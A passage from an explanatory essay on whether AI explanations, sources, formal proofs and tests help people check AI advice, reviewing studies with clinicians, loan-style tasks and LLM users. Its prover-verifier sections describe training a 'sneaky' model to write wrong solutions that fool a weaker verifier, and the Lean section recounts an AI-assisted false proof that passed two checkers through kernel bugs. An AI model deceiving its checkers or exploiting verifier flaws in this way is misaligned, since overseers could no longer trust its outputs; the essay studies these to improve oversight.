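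Participants nevertheless liked the better explanations. In the beer review task, 70 percent of them found the model's help useful when it came with highlights chosen by a person and adapted to the model's confidence, compared with 57 percent when it showed only the confidence. A bank that chose its software by asking its officers which version they found useful could pay for explanations that did not improve the officers' decisions.

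### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe how Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants on a problem from their own work. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

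The clinicians first assessed two patients without a model. They then assessed six with a model's ratings, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to also see heat maps of the X-ray regions that the model had used. According to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*, a heat map appeared only when the model rated a diagnosis at 50 or more out of 100.

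| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.5% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heat maps | About 64% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and heat maps recovered only 2.3 of those points (95 percent interval, −2.7 to 7.2). The heat maps may have helped somewhat or not at all, but they almost certainly did not restore all the lost accuracy.

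These explanations contained a usable clue, because in patients over 80 the heat maps highlighted areas of low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. To use this clue, a clinician had to recognize that the highlighted area was bone, infer that the model was estimating age, and discount the model's rating. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey.

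The harm from bad advice was much larger than the benefit from good advice. If these estimates held in a hospital, the model would lower overall accuracy once about one patient in five received biased ratings without heat maps, or about one in three with them. The clinicians saw biased ratings for half of the patients they assessed with the model, which is probably far more than in normal use and may have made some clinicians suspicious.

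Other medical experiments have found little benefit from explanations. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time on their own, 87.7 percent with a model's prediction, and 88.5 percent when they also saw a saliency map. The last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7 percent) as having a low risk of bias.

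In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. The model's suggestions influenced their prescriptions, but adding feature scores to explain them did not increase that influence. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful were no more likely to have been influenced by them.

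### Explanations and sources from language models

A language model's explanation is easier to read than a heat map, and people usually get one without asking. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such explanations on 308 people, who each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. An assistant called Theta answered half of them correctly, though participants did not know this. Its answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. Participants could open the links but had agreed not to search elsewhere.

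The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the reduction in wrong answers accepted. Participants rated the justification in explained answers at about 5.5 out of 7 whether the answer was right or wrong. Even with sources, they did little better than chance, partly because the questions were hard and the wrong answers often seemed more plausible than the right ones.

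Few participants used the sources much, and 189 of the 308 never opened a link. When people opened one, they spent about 2.1 minutes on the question instead of 1.1. When Theta was wrong, they were right 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people who had sources but didn't open them. Some of that difference may be because more careful people open more links.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People accepted 69.7 percent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 percent of those with consistent ones. Readers can check for a contradiction without knowing the subject, but most readers here either missed or ignored it.

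In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that most of them could not solve. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of which were right.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
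|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people regardless of whether the answer is correct. Their figures only partly support this. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, but raised acceptance of right answers by almost 14. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

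Participants' opinions were again misleading. In 83 percent of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how DeepSeek-R1 had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 percent for the reasoning trace. But a different model had written the argument after DeepSeek-R1 answered, so the argument could not describe how DeepSeek-R1 had reached that answer.

The layout of the reasoning also affects how well people find mistakes. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people reasoning by GPT-5 in six formats, from a bare answer to a plan followed by its execution. They inserted a single error, such as a wrong sum or a false premise, into some of the reasoning and asked participants to find it. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors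 in a plain sequence of steps. With the preferred formats, they also more often reported errors in correct reasoning. The planted errors may have been easier to find than a model's own mistakes, which can affect several steps at once.

### Averages over 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments differed in their tasks, models and participants, but all reported how well people did alone, how well the model did alone, and how well the two did together. Many had several conditions, so the 106 experiments gave 370 results.

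To compare results measured in different units, the researchers used Hedges' g:

g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / (typical spread of scores within the groups)

The full formula also corrects slightly for small samples. If scores within a group typically vary by ten percentage points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of five points.

| People and model together, compared with | g | 95% interval |
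|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the model was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with a model's help than without it, but worse than whichever of the two, person or model, was better alone. Showing people an explanation or the model's confidence made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers spend less effort on explanations and confidence and more on how to divide the work between people and models. Only three of the experiments gave people and the model separate parts of a task in advance.

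Deference could explain the result where the model was better, because people who sometimes follow a better adviser end up with an accuracy between their own and the adviser's. It cannot explain the gains where people were better than the model, because following a worse adviser at random lowers accuracy. These people must have known, at least to some extent, when to follow the model.

Vaccaro and colleagues cite a research group that used the same experimental design for different tasks. In recognizing fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the model 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the model 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. When the model outperformed people,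 combining the two was usually less accurate than the model alone, and a bank is most likely to buy a model that outperforms its officers.

The effect also varied by type of task, with g at −0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options, as loan officers do, and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The second figure comes from only 34 results, and its interval includes zero.

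The average effect of explanations calls for some caution because the results varied far more than chance would produce. An average near zero could combine helpful explanations with harmful ones. The experiments in the analysis also differed in many other ways. The analysis ends in June 2023, so it includes little on the language models people use now.

### When people learn whether they were right

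Explanations might help more if people could learn which ones to believe. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger and colleagues) examined the same 74 papers for anything that would let participants learn. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the correct answers. Only ten of the papers included feedback, and those ten supplied 98 of the 370 results.

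The August 2026 version of the analysis compares people and model together with the better of the two. Positive values therefore mean complementary performance.

| Results from experiments with explanations | Number | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The two groups differed by 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when feedback lets people learn how reliable the model is.

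The evidence for this is suggestive but weak. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero and rests on only 24 results. No experiment randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the experiments that provided it may differ from the others in other ways. But the direction of the effect stayed the same when the researchers accounted for a dozen other characteristics, one at a time.

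A positive value also does not mean that explanations caused the gain. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, which included feedback, participants outperformed both the model and people working alone, but they did just as well without explanations. Researchers would have to vary feedback and explanations independently in the same experiment to separate their effects.

Feedback also has to be quick and accurate for people to learn much from it. In the review experiments, it came within seconds. A loan officer may wait years to see whether a borrower repays, and by then the bank may have replaced the model.

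### Whether participants had a fair chance

Jessica Hullman and colleagues argue that many experiments are unfair to their participants. As Berger and colleagues summarize the argument, some studies give participants too little information for even an ideally rational person to identify the correct response, so calling those participants biased is unwarranted.

Suppose a researcher shows participants a loan applicant's income and debts, along with a model's prediction, and asks whether the applicant repaid. Participants who do not know how often such borrowers repay, or how accurate the model is, have no basis for deciding when to overrule it.

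The criticism applies especially to the experiments on language models. Palod and colleagues chose problems that participants could not solve, so that they would have to depend on the explanation. Participants who saw Theta's answer without sources had almost nothing to check it against, and did not know that Theta's answers were wrong half the time. People used to assistants that are right far more often could reasonably have trusted it.

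It applies less well to the review experiments, in which participants had the whole text and judged it correctly more than 80 percent of the time on their own. The clinicians were also usually right without a model, about 73 percent of the time, but did much worse after seeing biased ratings. They had the same information about the patients both times, so their accuracy fell because of how they used the advice.

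The criticism also does not make explanations more useful. If people cannot tell right advice from wrong with the information they have, an explanation that adds no evidence will not change that. Many people who use AI advice are in this position, and for them the experiments show a realistic result, even if "bias" is the wrong name for it.

### Getting people to check

An explanation can only help people who read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants predicted whether university students would drop out. They gave a first answer, saw a model's suggestion, and then decided. In one case, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87 percent missed it. Across all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the suggestion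 and explanation 44.8 percent of the time.

This does not mean that they were careless throughout. The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, and everyone who saw it had already given the answer the model suggested. People generally took about half as long over their final decision when the model agreed with them. Their accuracy rose from 65.5 to 72.3 percent after they saw the suggestions, close to the model's own 73 percent. They seem to have read explanations mainly to settle disagreements. This saves time, but errors go unnoticed when the person and the model make the same mistake.

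Deciding first is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a case before they can accept the advice. In the apartment-price experiments, deciding first also removed the disadvantage of seeing the model's weights. Buçinca and colleagues compared three forcing designs with ordinary explanations in 2021. According to Spillner and colleagues, the forcing designs reduced over-reliance more, but participants liked them less.

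Reviewers disagree about how much cognitive forcing achieves. Raees and Papangelis list it among the few measures that improved reliance, along with second opinions. Zhu and colleagues read the same research as showing that it reduces over-reliance without making reliance more appropriate. For example, if forcing leads officers who must choose between approval and refusal to reject ten more wrong recommendations and ten more right ones, over-reliance falls but they make as many mistakes as before.

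Checking also takes time. In the dropout experiment, people spent about four times as long on the final decision with a written explanation as with none, and about three times as long with a bar chart, although both described the same feature scores. People spent an extra minute when they opened Theta's sources, which would add more than three hours over 200 loan applications. Officers with a daily quota may stop checking, especially if the model is usually right and they dislike the procedure.

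The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed that systems show evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one, an approach that Fok and Weld also discuss. People then have no recommendation to accept without thinking, but they have to do more of the work themselves.

Palod and colleagues also tested showing participants arguments for and against the model's answer, along with the answer itself. Only this group accepted clearly more right answers and noticeably fewer wrong ones than the group that saw no explanation. But it still accepted 46.9 percent of wrong answers, compared with 54.2 percent without an explanation, which is a small difference for groups of 25. Its overall share of correct judgments was the same as that of the group that saw the full reasoning trace. Among people who said they already knew the solution, those who saw both sides judged the model's answer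 correctly 61.5 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for those who saw no explanation. Few people said this, so the difference may be due to chance, but seeing an argument against a right answer could plausibly lead someone to reject it.

The most useful kind of support may also depend on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with university students. In the first, 27 students tried to work out the missing picture in visual patterns. They were right 37 percent of the time alone, 49.8 percent after seeing a model's answer, and 48.8 percent after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation, although it did not make them more accurate than the answer alone.

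A second experiment, with 100 students, compared different kinds of support on similar puzzles. The researchers chose puzzles so that the model was right 60 percent of the time. Students working alone were right 24.6 percent of the time, and those who saw the model's answer were right between 53.5 and 60.5 percent of the time. Written explanations, heat maps and probabilities for each option made no significant difference.

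In the third experiment, 80 students answered LSAT questions, again with a model that was 60 percent accurate, and this time the explanations helped.

| What came with the model's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Students right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
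| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the language model's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, and they were the only group to do better than the model alone. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a question that is also a written argument, because the reader can compare the two directly. The reader has to translate a written explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes and positions before using it.

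The experiments do not establish that the match between explanation and task was responsible. ChatGPT-5 wrote the explanations for the logic questions, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote those for the puzzles. Each group had only 20 students, and no group answered the logic questions without a model, so we don't know how well these students would have done alone. The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues, who had limited them to two sentences. These explanations had a weaker effect, which suggests that an explanation's content matters as well as its form. Even with the best explanations, students left more than half of the model's wrong answers uncorrected.

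## Answers produced so that people can check them

A path drawn through a maze is useful because anyone can check it against the walls. Most answers don't come with anything this easy to check, but researchers can sometimes train a model to provide something checkable, or require it to answer in a form that a simple program can check. These methods don't try to describe what the model computed.

### Training a model against a weaker judge

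Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) wanted machine-learning systems to produce outputs that people, or better-understood systems that need less compute, could check. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, they designed a game for two neural networks. The verifier is weak but trusted, and is trained to answer a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover is stronger but untrusted, and is trained to make the verifier answer "yes", even if the right answer is "no".

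In one task, the verifier had to decide whether a picture contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learned to look there. If the picture had no plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected that patch.

Anil and colleagues wanted the outcome of the game to have two properties from the theory of interactive proofs. Completeness means that some prover can always convince the verifier when the true answer is "yes". Soundness means that no prover can convince it when the true answer is "no".

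They proved that the game reliably leads to both properties only if the verifier settles on a way of checking before it sees the question, and the prover then responds. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information. If the verifier sees the question first, it can settle on a fixed answer to that question and never learn to check anything. The prover also has to be an opponent some of the time, because verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

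Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the idea to language models that write out solutions to school mathematics problems. They measured legibility by how accurately people could judge whether a solution was correct. As a comparison, they first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimized ones.

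The game itself ran in rounds. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiments the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. In the first half of a round, the verifier studied a mixture of right and wrong solutions and learned to score the right ones higher. In the second half, the prover wrote solutions to other problems. A prompt randomly gave it either a helpful or a "sneaky" role, and each solution earned

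reward = c × h × V′ if V′ is above 0, and −1 otherwise

where V′ is the amount by which the verifier's score exceeds the average for that batch of solutions. The value of c is 1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, and h is 1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky one. A wrong solution that scores 0.5 above average therefore earns 0.5 in the sneaky role and loses 0.5 in the helpful role. A solution that fails to convince the verifier costs the prover a full point in either role. For the next round, the researchers added the new solutions to the verifier's training data, so tricks that had worked once stopped working.

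In OpenAI's example of how the tricks changed, Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. In round 3, its arithmetic was correct, but it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three and concluded that the father was 75. A reader can notice the first mistake from the solution alone, but has to go back to the question to find the second.

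Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the starting model's, but it had gained only half as much accuracy as the model trained purely for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracy of the two models at 60 and 80 percent.

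The method depended on the difference in size between the two models. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than usual, and when the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but not legible. The evidence about people is limited to problems that most adults could solve themselves, so it is unclear whether such training would help people check answers to problems they could not solve. The training also leaves behind a model that has practised writing wrong solutions that look right. Contractors became worse at judging this model's solutions as the rounds went on, although this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as flawed.

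Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by training one model only to solve problems and a second to rewrite its solutions for a weaker verifier without changing the final answer. The solver was right on 57.0 percent of the test problems and the rewritten solutions on 56.9 percent, while a single model trained in the older way reached only 22.3 percent. The experiment shows that rewriting can preserve accuracy, but the models were small and old, and no people judged whether the rewritten solutions were easier to check. The rewritten solution also may not reflect how the solver found its answer, but this does not matter for checking it.

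### Proofs that a computer checks

People who check a written solution may get tired or skip a step. A formal proof avoids this problem. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines it as a proof that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers normally do the checking, and the program most popular with mathematicians is Lean. The user writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a part of Lean called the kernel checks every step. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) presents Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result.

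Someone who relies on a formally proved theorem doesn't have to understand the proof, or even read it. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and runs to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines that its AI had generated in 11 days. Reading it nonstop at one line per second would take five months.

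Reservoir's *Comparator* describes a tool for checking a proof from an untrusted source, such as an AI model. The user supplies the theorem and a list of acceptable axioms, statements that a proof may assume without proving. A proof passes only if it proves exactly the user's theorem, assumes nothing outside the list, and is accepted by Lean's kernel. The list matters because authors can fill a gap in a Lean proof with a placeholder called "sorry", which counts as an extra axiom.

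All of this assumes that the kernel has no bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. Lean accepted the proof, and so did a separate checker called nanoda. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. The latest version of nanoda had already fixed its bug, and Lean's developers posted a fix for theirs an hour after they received the report. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), Lean's bug could also defeat Comparator.

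Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, used the case to question the value of independent checkers. He knew of none that had caught an error missed by a proof assistant's own kernel, and compared them to a spare car that also breaks down. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system from OpenAI had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. This suggests that a second checker helps, though it can fail on a proof built to get past both.

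*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four more kernels that Lean's developers have since added. One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that its rules cannot lead to a contradiction if the underlying set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, so users still have to trust the official kernel to some extent. The new kernels are also not all independent, since one is a translation of con-leche into another programming language. The default check uses only the official kernel, but users can choose a stricter check in which every kernel must accept the proof.

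### What a person still has to read

No kernel can determine whether a formal theorem means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with a short attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This version is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, but the author would discover the mistake when every attempt at a proof failed. Accidentally making a statement too weak is more dangerous. If the author had excluded zero but written n = 3 instead of n ≥ 3, Lean would accept a valid proof of a much easier theorem.

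A mathematician who knows Lean can check a two-line statement at a glance, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. According to Xena, the fact that the proof works is by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

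The Comparator documentation shows how a valid proof can leave a question unanswered. Suppose a challenge asks the solver to fill in a blank and prove that the entry is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The challenge's author wants "true" or "false", but a solver could enter the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself. Lean would correctly accept this proof, even though it doesn't show whether the hypothesis is true. The documentation therefore requires a person or another program to inspect what goes into such blanks.

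The 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI posted on October 6, 2026 show both the strength of formal proofs and the need to read their statements. An internal OpenAI model produced the manuscripts, and about 45 percent came with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that dates from 1960, but its code covers only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main result, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

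OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code, according to Xena. Lean's kernel checks every step, so it would not have accepted a formal version of the faulty argument. But the withdrawals are weak evidence that the papers with code are more reliable, because all three resulted from the same mistake. More than half of the collection had no code, so that mistake could easily have been in the papers without code by chance.

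A formal proof of the right theorem does not necessarily verify the paper that accompanies it. An AI system that turns a written proof into Lean code is usually considered successful if Lean accepts any proof of the theorem, even one that differs from the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examined OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. Someone who only needs the theorem can rely on the formal proof, but anyone who wants to reuse a step from the written argument has to check that step separately.

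### The debate about the four-color theorem

Long before AI wrote proofs that nobody can read, philosophers were arguing about such proofs. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any flat map can be colored with four colors so that neighboring regions differ. They showed that the smallest map needing five colors would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then found that none of these arrangements could occur in such a map, so no such map exists. The calculations were far too long for anyone to repeat by hand.

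Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that a traditional proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and see that it is correct. People accepted the computer's part of the proof of the four-color theorem because they had evidence that the machine worked. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians who accepted the theorem had changed their idea of proof and let a kind of experiment into mathematics.

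Paul Teller replied that surveyability only affects how people find out whether something is a proof, not whether it is one. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that mathematicians had always relied on calculations and assumed that whoever did them had made no mistakes. On this view, the computer only changed how much of the proof rested on such evidence.

In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four color theorem in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. Instead of trusting a long argument on paper and software written for that one problem, as they had to with the 1976 proof, readers now have to trust a general checker that people have used for many other theorems, and a short statement they can read for themselves. Tymoczko was right that this trust still rests on experience, and the Collatz case shows that experience can be misleading. But mathematicians now have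 much better evidence for the theorem, although they still don't have a simple explanation of why four colors are enough.

### Citations, tests and critiques

Very little of the advice people get from AI can be proved like a theorem, so they need other ways to check it. The most familiar is a citation. A reader who opens it can confirm that the source exists and contains the claim, but not that the source is right or that other sources agree. For example, if a lending system links the words "two missed payments" to the applicant's file, the loan officer will find two missed payments there, even if one is another person's and was recorded in the file by mistake. Software can also split a text into individual facts and check each against a reference work. Even if every fact passes, the text can mislead by leaving something out, such as that the applicant has since paid both bills. Citations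 also don't protect people who don't open them, and in the experiment with the assistant Theta, most participants never opened one.

People usually check program code by running a set of tests. Passing a test proves that the program gives the expected result for that input, but only suggests that it will for others. A program that fails on one input in 100 still has about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 randomly chosen tests. A faulty program is more likely to pass if it fails only on unusual inputs that the tests leave out, or if whoever wrote it could see the tests and made the code fit only those cases.

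Code can also have a formal proof. For example, a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a file compression library, into Lean. The translation passed the test suite, and the AI then proved it correct. De Moura (2026), in the talk *Lean*, described this in March as a proof "for every possible input". The theorem on the slides of his May talk is slightly narrower. It states that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gibibyte, at any compression level, returns the original. This covers far more cases than any set of tests could, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, so users need other evidence that the files get smaller.

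A second model can look for mistakes in the first model's answer. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites research by Saunders and colleagues in which such critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. When a critique points to a particular step, the reader can check whether the objection to it is right. If the critic finds nothing, the reader learns much less, because the second model may miss the same mistakes as the first. Language models that act as judges also tend to favor their own answers, and to favor answers based on position or length. A critic can even invent a flaw in a correct answer, and a reader without the necessary knowledge may believe it.

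Zhang and colleagues simulated this kind of questioning by having one model challenge another's answers to difficult questions. Answers that were not revised were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others, so a user could not assume that an answer was right just because it had stayed the same under questioning.

The main proposal is to let a person question the model and accept its claim only after enough small checks, each with a known chance of exposing a false claim. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule meets all 50 of its requirements, but the schedule violates one. An organizer who checks one requirement at random has a 2 percent chance of finding the violation. The organizer would need 149 such random checks to have a 95 percent chance, so checking all 50 requirements once would be quicker.

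Random checks save work only when a mistake anywhere in the answer is likely to show up in each check. Zhang and colleagues give the example of checking the product of two large matrices (tables of numbers). To check whether A × B = C, a person picks a column r of random zeros and ones and compares A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes far less arithmetic than the full multiplication. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so its chance of passing five checks, each with a new random column, is at most about 3 percent.

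Extra checks also give the person more chances to reject a true claim by mistake. If someone carries out each check correctly 98 percent of the time, a true claim has at least a 90 percent chance of passing five checks, but that minimum falls to 67 percent for twenty. Zhang and colleagues assume these reliability figures instead of measuring them, and their simulations involved no people. Using the method for a real task would require measuring how reliably people do the checks and how often false claims pass.

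### Parole, hiring and prognosis

None of the methods above can confirm a forecast, such as whether a prisoner will commit another crime if released, how well an applicant would do a job, or how long a patient is likely to live. People can check that a model has correctly reported the prison record, the applicant's certificates or the patient's scans, but nothing available at the time of the decision can show whether the forecast is right.

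Training a model to write more legible reasons would not solve this. Kirchner and colleagues list two conditions for their method. First, people must be able to put the reasons for an answer into words. They give the example of recognizing a face, which is easy to do but hard to justify. A doctor's impression that a patient is getting worse may be similar. Second, the researchers must have correct answers to train with. Parole boards and employers, like banks, learn the outcomes only for the people they accept. Employers may also disagree about what counts as doing the job well.

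A developer without correct answers could still reward a model for reasons that a judge finds convincing. Kirchner and colleagues tried this on the mathematics problems, with no helpful or sneaky role and no reward for being right. In each round, the prover learned to write wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly, and the round continued until fewer than 20 percent of the prover's answers were correct. They then trained a better verifier on those solutions, and the prover generally took longer to exploit the verifiers of later rounds. They could improve the verifier only because they knew which solutions were wrong, whereas a parole board would see only that the reports had become more persuasive.

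One patient's outcome does little to test a prognosis, just as one repaid loan does little to test an estimated risk of default. A hospital has to look at many patients who were given the same prognosis and count how many survive.

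## Whether tested reliability can replace explanation

Hospitals can measure how often a system's forecasts or diagnoses are right, whether or not anyone understands how it works. Some philosophers and medical researchers argue that a good enough record is sufficient, so a doctor can follow a well-tested model without an explanation, much as doctors have long prescribed drugs whose effects nobody could explain.

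### The argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that tested reliability can replace explanation in medicine. Doctors often learn that a treatment works long before anyone knows why. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century, and researchers are still unsure how it works.

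Convincing theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had higher rates of lung cancer and death than the comparison group.

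London adds that inaccuracy harms patients. A hospital that picks a less accurate model because its doctors can understand it will miss some diseases that a more accurate model would catch, so London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". This argument applies only where the understandable model is less accurate, and on some data it is at least as accurate.

London wants regulators to limit each model, however well it scores, to the tasks on which researchers have tested it, as they approve a drug for particular conditions. London applies this to the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk. The rating was correct for patients who received their usual intensive care, but nobody had tested whether the model could identify who could safely go home, so using it to decide that would have been a mistake.

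That is a fair description of the mistake, but the mistake also shows a limit of testing. A trial in which the model decided who went home would have exposed the problem, but some asthma patients would probably have died. Reading the learned rules exposed it without putting anyone at risk.

The comparison with drugs has another weakness. An aspirin tablet has the same composition in every hospital and from one year to the next, but a model's output depends on the local scanners and records, and vendors regularly replace the model.

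### Reliability as a reason to believe a result

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a theory they call computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. The formal version compares two probabilities:

P(next results are trustworthy, given a reliable process) > P(next results are trustworthy, given an unreliable process that was right before by luck)

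This is a reason to value reliability, but it leaves open how to recognize it and how much is enough. To recognize it, Durán and Jongsma use four indicators that Durán and Formanek had proposed for computer simulations. The table applies them to one of Durán and Jongsma's examples, a program that calculates chemotherapy doses.

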